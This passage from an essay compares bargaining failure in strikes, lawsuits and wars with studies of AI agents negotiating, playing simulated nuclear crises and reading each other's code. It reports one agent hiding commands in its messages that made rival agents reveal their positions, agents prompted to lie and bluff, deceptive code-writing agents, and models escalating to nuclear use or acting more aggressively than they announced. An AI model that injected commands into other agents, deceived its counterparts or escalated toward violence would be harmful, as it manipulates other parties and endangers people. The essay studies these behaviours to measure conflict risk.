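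Disagreements large enough to lead to trial occur mainly in close cases. Suppose the strength of a plaintiff's case is scored from 0 to 100, the court finds for the plaintiff above 50, and each side's guess at the score is typically off by 5 points. If the true score is 80 and the two sides guess 85 and 75, both are almost certain that the plaintiff will win, so they settle. If the true score is close to 50 and the plaintiff guesses 55 and the defendant 45, the plaintiff puts its chance of winning at 84 percent and the defendant puts it at 16 percent. They go to trial because their estimates differ by 68 percentage points.

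Trials are therefore an unrepresentative sample of disputes. If both sides have equal amounts at stake and estimate accurately, the model implies that plaintiffs win about half of all trials, even if they would have won nine tenths of the cases that settled. Real win rates differ a lot between types of suit, possibly because one side often has more to lose, such as a company that fears a verdict will encourage others to sue. But this explanation makes the theory hard to refute.

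Fearon's objection to mutual optimism applies here too, since a rational defendant should wonder why the plaintiff is so confident. The later models based on private information avoid this problem by having one side make an offer that only opponents with strong cases turn down, as in Slantchev's example.

If wars are like trials in this respect, they come disproportionately from disputes whose outcome was hard to predict. AI agents could then settle thousands of lopsided disputes and still often fail to reach a settlement when they are evenly matched.

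### Comparing these failures with war

| Failure | Counted per | Place and period | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | Large contract negotiation | United States, 1970–1989 | 10% |
| Strike, lockout or holdout | Large contract negotiation | United States, 1970–1989 | 57% |
| Trial | Federal civil case closed | United States, 2012 | 1.2% |
| Trial | Federal civil case closed | United States, year to September 2025 | 0.4% |
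| Trial | Federal contract suit between parties from different states | United States, year to September 2025 | 1.7% |
| War | Militarised dispute | World, 1816–2010 | About 4% |

The strike rate is more than twice the rate of war per dispute, and a like-for-like comparison would probably widen the gap. Contracts expire on a schedule, whether or not the two sides are quarrelling, whereas a dispute between states enters the data only after one of them threatens or uses force. Lawsuits are more like militarised disputes, because filing one is already an escalation.

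Enforcement of agreements can't explain the whole pattern, since it is available in both strikes and lawsuits, yet the strike rate is above the rate of war and the trial rate is below it. Courts can also impose an outcome if the parties fail to agree, and in the United States they make each side hand over relevant documents before the trial. A union seldom learns as much about a firm's finances. So the low trial rate may be due as much to forced disclosure as to enforceable promises. Labour contracts also leave some commitment problems unsolved. A firm that gives in now may face a bigger demand when the contract expires, and the union can't easily promise not to make one.

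Strikes and trials are far less destructive than wars, which probably makes people more willing to risk them. But this doesn't explain why there are so many more strikes than trials, and in Cramton and Tracy's model, making a dispute more expensive doesn't by itself make it rarer. Cost has more effect on whether the union chooses a strike or a holdout, which is one reason there were nearly five holdouts for every strike.

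Repeated dealings could make conflict more or less likely, as they can between states. David Card found that strikes were more common when the previous negotiation had involved a short strike, and less common when it had involved a long strike or none.

Strikes and lawsuits also involve people who bargain on behalf of others. In a 1969 model by Orley Ashenfelter and George Johnson, union leaders sometimes know that their members expect too much but prefer a strike to being accused of selling out. The strike then lowers the members' expectations. Lawyers who charge by the hour may gain from a trial, while those who take a share of the award may prefer a quick settlement. An AI agent could face similar pressures if its owner judged it by how hard it bargained.

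People also tend to overrate their own side. In a 1990s experiment, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues had pairs of people negotiate over a real accident claim. Of the pairs who knew which side they were on before reading the evidence, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of those who found out afterwards. An AI agent could avoid some of this bias by estimating the outcome before it learned whom it represented, if its owner allowed that.

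### Agents that can make promises but still have secrets

The strike data suggest that binding promises alone would not make bargaining failure rare among AI agents. If the agents kept information private and nobody could impose a settlement, a failure rate of about 10 percent, as with strikes, seems a better first guess than the trial rate. If an outside authority could force them to disclose evidence and would decide any dispute they didn't settle, a rate nearer 1 or 2 percent would be reasonable. Both guesses come from human disputes in one country, and the strike figures are more than 35 years old.

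There is also a theoretical limit on what promises can achieve. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that if a buyer and a seller each know privately how much they value a good, and it isn't certain that the buyer values it more, no voluntary procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. In an example from Ausubel and colleagues, each valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the best possible procedure lets the two trade only if the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by more than 0.25. This procedure captures 84 percent of the possible gains, but the two fail to trade in about 44 percent of the cases in which both could have gained.

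Those failures waste little because they happen when there is little to gain. The result also doesn't apply to every dispute. If both sides know that the buyer values the good more, a fixed price between the two ranges of valuations always produces a deal, much as a fixed split can prevent war between two sides that are unsure only about each other's costs of fighting. But the result shows that bargaining can fail often even when agents keep every promise. The best procedure depends on a promise to walk away from some deals that both sides know would benefit them. Agents that couldn't bind themselves would be tempted to reopen talks, and expecting to do so would give them more reason to bluff in the first round.

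AI agents could exchange offers much faster than people, but that might not help. In screening models, faster offers make strikes shorter, because the union can't stop itself from lowering its demand. Hart's *Bargaining and Strikes* (1989) shows that long strikes are still possible in such models if there is a small delay between offers and the firm's profits start to fall after a certain point. An agent that could commit to not lowering its demand would escape this pressure to concede, so its disputes could last longer. In signalling models the speed of offers hardly matters, because the informed side has to let enough of the contract period pass without a deal to be believed. That was about 9 percent of the contract in the example above, so if two AI agents were negotiating a contract that lasted an hour, the firm's agent would have to wait about five and a half minutes.

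Having other partners to bargain with would help more. In markets with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, Ausubel and colleagues report that the loss from private information shrinks roughly with the square of that number, so ten times as many traders would cut it to about a hundredth. This helps little when two agents want the same territory or the same computers, since neither can bargain with someone else instead. Easy ways to verify each other's claims would matter more to them, because Cramton and Tracy's explanation of strikes applies only when private information is hard to check.

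## How today's AI systems behave when they bargain or face a crisis

Researchers have already had language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, negotiate with each other, play the leaders of rival states and write programs that read a rival's code. Between about 1 percent and a third of the negotiations ended without a deal, depending on the study, and almost every game in one set of simulated nuclear crises reached the nuclear level. Most of these figures can't be used as rates of bargaining failure, because the researchers were asking other questions and left out conditions that the theory of war depends on.

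### Negotiations that end without a deal

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test, a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries each wrote instructions for a negotiating agent. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Every agent negotiated with every other, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Some were about the price of a chair. In others, a landlord and a tenant or a recruiter and a job candidate had several points to settle and could both gain by trading concessions. The agents were told that they could walk away.

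About 32 percent of the chair talks and 31 percent of the talks with several issues ended without a deal, roughly three times the strike rate in large American wage negotiations. Vaccaro and colleagues don't give each side's walk-away price, so we can't tell how many of the chair talks could have succeeded. The published averages and spreads allow a rough estimate for the talks with several issues. A deal was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides combined, almost regardless of its terms, while an impasse seems to have been worth only about 1,000. If so, most of the talks that ended in impasse could have succeeded.

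The agents had private information, and their deals were final. They couldn't fight, and neither side's strength changed over time, so a failure to agree is closer to a strike than to a war. How often they reached a deal also depended heavily on the prompts the contestants wrote. One prompt read "Be the worst negotiator possible", and another told its agent to lie, bluff and never show weakness. The researchers had a second model score each prompt for warmth from 0 to 100. Their fitted equation implies that the coldest agents reached a deal in about 55 percent of their negotiations over a chair, and the warmest in about 73 percent.

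The agent that claimed the most value for itself hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. Governments can't do this to each other, so if language models remain vulnerable to such commands, secrets may cause fewer bargaining failures between them than between states. But an agent that knows it can't keep a secret might refuse to talk at all.

Companies including Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI agents to negotiate with suppliers (MIT Sloan, 2026). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 negotiations over a supply contract. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was. The buyer and seller took turns proposing a quantity and a payment, and each round of delay made the deal worth less.

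Only 1.1 percent of these talks ended without a deal. Perfectly rational bargainers would have reached one every time, so this is the closest any of these studies comes to a true failure rate. But it leaves out most of the waste, which came from delay. The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for rational bargainers, and the delay used up between 21 and 34 percent of the possible gains, depending on how quickly Liang and Xu made those gains shrink. If each extra round destroys a tenth of the remaining value, for example, agents that settle in the third round lose 19 percent.

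The strongest models took 3.25 rounds on average and the weakest took 2.75, but the strongest captured 98.9 percent of the possible gains, before counting delay, and the weakest only 91 percent. The weakest models also accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of talks, which the strongest never did. A high rate of agreement can therefore be a sign of poor bargaining, if an agent settles because it can't tell that a deal is worse than no deal.

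Language models don't always settle as readily as Liang and Xu's did. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026) reports 1,080 trials in which agents bargained on behalf of road traffic, and 330 of them (31 percent) ended without agreement. Agreement was less common when the two sides had equal traffic densities. This loosely resembles the pattern in lawsuits, where evenly balanced cases are the ones that go to trial. Conflict escalated in every failed trial but in only 2.7 percent of the successful ones. Escalation may not have caused the failures, since talks that are going badly tend to turn hostile.

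Some of the failures look like the clashing demands that worry Clifton. *Sharing the Road* (2026) follows two negotiations with such demands in detail. In one, the agents' public claims added up to 110 percent of what there was to divide, then 105 percent, then 100 percent, at which point they reached a deal. In the other, the agents kept justifying incompatible claims for five rounds and never reached a deal. Their public claims sometimes differed from their private targets, so each had some room to bluff. The deadlock came from stubbornness rather than commitment, because neither agent could bind itself to a demand in advance.

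### What an agreement rate can hide

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) describes a test of whether language models adjust their demands to their bargaining power, as states do in Fearon's model. The test used a sale in which the seller would take no less than 225,000 dollars and the buyer would pay no more than 235,000. Human negotiators adapted to the situation, but the four models tended to start at one end of the range and aim for a fixed point, whatever their leverage. If an agent demanded the same share with a 30 percent chance of winning a war as with a 70 percent chance, a well-informed rival would sometimes do better by fighting. These models might therefore be worse at settling disputes in which one side is much stronger, which the theory treats as easy to settle when both sides know the odds.

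Agents that bargain better wouldn't necessarily reach agreement more often. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Google DeepMind, 2026) compares 216 people, several leading language models and a set of Bayesian agents, which are statistical programs written for the task, in the same bargaining games. The Bayesian agents earned the most, by making aggressive offers that the other players often rejected. The language models were more conservative and earned about as much as the people did. The Bayesian agents took the same gamble as in Slantchev's example, where the tougher demand gives a better average result despite the risk of war. If future agents bargain more like the Bayesian programs, they could fail to agree more often than today's models do.

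Measured failure rates also depend on how outcomes are counted. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) first recorded three failures in 30 negotiations with a small Llama model. The transcripts showed that two of the three had ended in a clear agreement, which the software missed because the agents hadn't written "ACCEPT" in the required way. Correcting this lowered the failure rate from 10 percent to about 3. The opposite mistake is to count a deal that nobody carries out as a success. *TradeWar* (2026), a test in which agents negotiate over tariffs and trade, includes talks that end in a broad verbal agreement but never produce a valid tariff or any real change in trade. For states, such a case could be a commitment problem that only shows up later.

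### Simulated nuclear crises

Early research on how language models behave in crises used older systems. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models run invented countries in a wargame. Most of the models escalated, sometimes suddenly, even in scenarios that began without a conflict. They tended to build up weapons in response to each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

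In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three much newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all.

On each turn, both leaders announced what they meant to do and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Their actions didn't have to match their words. Whoever chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A game ended when one side gained enough territory, time ran out, a side surrendered, or both chose all-out nuclear war.

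In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side reached the level of a tactical nuclear strike. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which they did 45 times (about 7 percent of their choices). After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed off only 25 percent of the time.

Not all of the 20 games seem to involve deliberate nuclear use. Payne counts any action at or above the level of a tactical strike, and two of the higher levels are threats against cities. Each nuclear-level move also had a 5 to 15 percent chance of accidentally becoming more extreme. Both times GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action that an accident escalated.

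More importantly, the game has no bargaining range. Any territory one side gained, the other lost, fighting didn't shrink the territory, and the leaders had no way to sign an agreement that divided it. Fighting wore down both armies, but the armies didn't count towards the result. Payne finds the lack of concessions puzzling and alarming, and suggests that training may have made it hard for the models to give in. A simpler explanation is that under these rules a concession nearly always gave up territory and brought nothing in return. The rules also gave the leaders a reason to use nuclear weapons. Until one side had used a tactical weapon, a threat to destroy the other's cities gained no more territory than a lesser nuclear threat.

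The game included some of the theory's other conditions. Each side had private information, since only the side that suffered an accident knew that it was one. Two of the seven scenarios described a rising and a declining power, and the models often argued that they had to act before their chance passed. No leader could make a binding promise. Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini only half the time. Claude's exceptions came mostly at the higher levels, where it usually acted more aggressively than it had said it would.

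The same model could behave very differently in different games. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models because it held back while they escalated. In games with a deadline, it escalated far more and won six of eight. The prospect of future dealings is one of the restraints on states, and a deadline removes it. But Payne points out that the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so he can't tell how much of the change the deadline caused.

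Playing against a copy didn't reliably lead to restraint either. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went further than announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. A game between two copies of Claude reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. These are single games with different scenarios, but they suggest that agents running on the same model won't always recognise a common interest in holding back.

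### The same question asked many times

Payne's 21 games are too few to show how stable the models' choices are. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models could advise a state to do nothing, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The researchers changed which country the model was advising, added or left out alarming sentences, and asked every version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

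In the escalation scenarios, ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons least often, in 8 percent of its answers. GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu, did so most often, in 23 percent. Almost all the nuclear choices across the models were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose actual nuclear use most often, 1.9 percent of the time.

Part of the apparent contradiction with Payne's result comes from counting nuclear use per decision instead of per game. The two players in Payne's games made an average of about 31 decisions between them. If each decision had an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would include at least one. The remaining difference could be due to the rules, the stories or the fact that Payne's models faced an opponent.

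Jensen and colleagues' figures don't measure how often bargaining fails either, because their scenarios have no opponent who can accept or refuse an offer, and the five options in a crisis don't include a settlement. A choice of "no escalation" could mean giving in, waiting or planning to negotiate. The figures do show how unstable the answers are, which matters for anyone hoping to measure the rate of bargaining failure.

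### Agents that read each other's code

The theorems on conditional commitment assume that an agent can correctly predict what another agent's program will do. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this, using 239 programs that people had written to play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. Each model had to predict whether each program would cooperate ten times in a row with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was correct about 88 percent of the time, and 84 percent after the researchers replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings. Models did worse on programs that make random choices, which is a problem for Oesterheld's more robust version of Tennenholtz's idea because it depends on a small random chance of cooperating.

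An error rate of 12 percent could cause many needless fights between peaceful programs. Suppose Fearon's two gunslingers each let a program decide for them. Each program keeps the peace if it judges the other to be peaceful, attacks if it doesn't, and judges correctly 88 percent of the time. That is accurate enough to deter an attacker, which would catch its victim by surprise only 12 percent of the time and earn about 33 dollars on average, compared with 50 from peace. False alarms are a bigger problem, because two peaceful programs would both judge correctly only 77 percent of the time. The other 23 percent of their meetings would end in a fight that neither had a reason to start.

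Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write such programs. The agents ran on Kimi-K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and their programs could read each other's code before playing ten rounds. In each round, both players got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they betrayed each other. If only one betrayed the other, the betrayer got 5 and the other got nothing. After each match, each agent could read its rival's last program and rewrite its own. The researchers ran ten matches in a row and repeated the series ten times. They also used a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid.

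Some agents had instructions to maximise their own score, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive when it was to their advantage. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but didn't score much better than their opponents. This mildly supports the idea that transparency discourages cheating, though only one model took part, and it had no weapons and no secrets about its strength. Each program was binding for only one match. The main measure was the average score, but a game like this could also show how often cooperation fails, because any round without mutual cooperation earns the pair 5 or 2 points in total instead of 6. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier study in which transparent agents trained by trial and error didn't learn to cooperate.

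Mistakes in reading code are avoidable, at least for short programs. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) proves what happens in every pairing of eight simple programs that can read each other. The proofs are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude models produced some of them. This kind of proof would eliminate the false alarms in the gunslinger example. But a language model is a huge neural network, not a few lines of logic, and nobody has produced such a proof about how one will act in a dispute.

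### How much the set-up shapes the results

| Study | Private information | Power shift | Binding promises | Cost of failing to settle | Is it a rate of bargaining failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, once a deal was made | Lost gains from the deal | Perhaps, for talks with several issues |
| Liang and Xu | Yes, held by the buyer | No | Yes, once a deal was made | Value lost in each round | Yes, but it leaves out delay |
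| Payne | Yes | In two of the seven stories | No | Lost forces, which didn't affect who won | No |
| Jensen and colleagues | No opponent | In the text of some scenarios at most | No | None | No |
| Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner | Little, since code was visible | No | For one match at a time | Lower scores | Not as reported |

None of these studies combines all four conditions. The negotiation studies come closest to measuring failure, but they don't include war. The crisis studies do, but they don't include a settlement. We therefore can't combine a 1 percent impasse rate from one kind of study with a 95 percent nuclear rate from the other.

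Sceptics also object that the results depend on the prompt, and several researchers who tested this found it partly true. In Jensen and colleagues' study, adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the option of a nuclear strike made three of the eight models choose nuclear options more often. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Even with identical wording, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a strike far less often when they had to reason in Japanese instead of English.

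In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the level of patience the prompt assigned to each agent accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in how the two sides split the gains. Removing the penalty for delay from the prompt made the talks longer, but the overall pattern of results stayed the same. So prompt wording may have less effect on whether agents reach a deal when there are clear gains to share than on whether they escalate in a crisis with no clear way out.

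Another objection is that researchers design their scenarios to escalate. Payne's scenario about a feared first strike includes the line "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations." A model that takes nuclear action after reading this is arguably following instructions. Payne answers a related charge, that his Cold War setting steered the models, by pointing out that they played both sides and behaved very differently from one another given the same text. This is good evidence that the text doesn't determine the outcome, but it doesn't show how often the models would have taken nuclear action with a calmer text. Rivera and colleagues' neutral scenarios address the objection more directly, though only for models that are now old.

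Models may also treat a wargame as fiction or as a test. A model that thinks it is helping to write a thriller has good reason to launch missiles, and one that suspects a test might behave better than usual. Payne didn't check for either effect. Jensen and colleagues used real countries instead of invented ones, but answering a multiple-choice question is still unlike making a real decision. Trials with real stakes are rare. Liang and Xu describe one at Anthropic, Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' personal belongings without a person approving each step. They report that more capable agents got better terms, but not how often the talks failed.

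Finally, developers soon replace the models that researchers test. Several of the models in these studies already have newer versions, and Payne expects his results to be superseded too. To check for this problem, Liang and Xu compared models from three levels of capability and roughly three generations. The stronger models made fewer bad deals, but the developer also mattered, and a more capable model didn't always beat a rival company's model. A failure rate measured on one set of models may therefore not apply to the next, even if we know that the next is more capable.

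### An experiment that would measure a usable rate

A better experiment would give two agents something to divide that they can use, such as computing time for their own tasks. They could exchange as many offers as they liked, and either could stop bargaining and fight at any point. A random draw with known odds would decide the winner, and fighting would destroy a known share of the computing time. The researchers would know the bargaining range in every dispute and could count how often the agents failed to reach a deal.

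Some of the disputes should have no acceptable deal, so that agents that always agree don't get a perfect score. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a negotiation test, includes such disputes and counts any agreement in them as an error. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) treats an impasse as correct if no deal was possible and as a failure if one was. Researchers should also check that agents carry out their deals and read a sample of the transcripts to catch counting errors like those the Llama test revealed.

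The next step is to vary the causes of war one at a time, as Quek did with human bargainers. In some disputes, each agent would know exactly what the other would lose by fighting, and in others it would have to guess. The balance of power would stay the same in some disputes and shift in others, by amounts above and below Powell's threshold. Some pairs would have tools to make binding promises or prove their strength, while others could only talk. Comparing the results with the theory's predictions would show which failures come from the agents' situation and which from poor bargaining.

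To address the objections about prompts, researchers should present the same disputes in several forms, such as a business negotiation, a military crisis and a plain numerical problem, and word each form in several ways. Some disputes should arise in the middle of ordinary work, so that the agents have no reason to think they are in a game. If the failure rate is 2 percent in one version and 40 percent in another, the main result is the spread, because no single figure is usable.

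The number of trials needed is manageable. To estimate a failure rate of about 4 percent to within one percentage point, researchers would need about 1,500 independent disputes. Estimating a rate of 0.4 percent to within a tenth of a point would take about 15,000. But if 1,500 disputes came from ten models, and results from the same model had a correlation of 0.1, they would give only as much information as about 94 independent disputes. Adding more models and more kinds of dispute would therefore help much more than repeating the same disputes with the same models.

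People should play the same games, as they did in the Google DeepMind study. No laboratory game can reproduce the fear or the stakes of a real war, so the agents' failure rate on its own would be weak evidence about serious conflict. The ratio of their failure rate to people's could be more useful. If people failed to settle 20 percent of these disputes and agents failed to settle 5 percent, a forecaster who started from the 4 percent of disputes between states that become wars might lower the estimate for agents to 1 percent. This assumes that the ratio would be the same outside the laboratory, which the experiment couldn't test. Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with each new generation of models, since the ratio could rise or fall.
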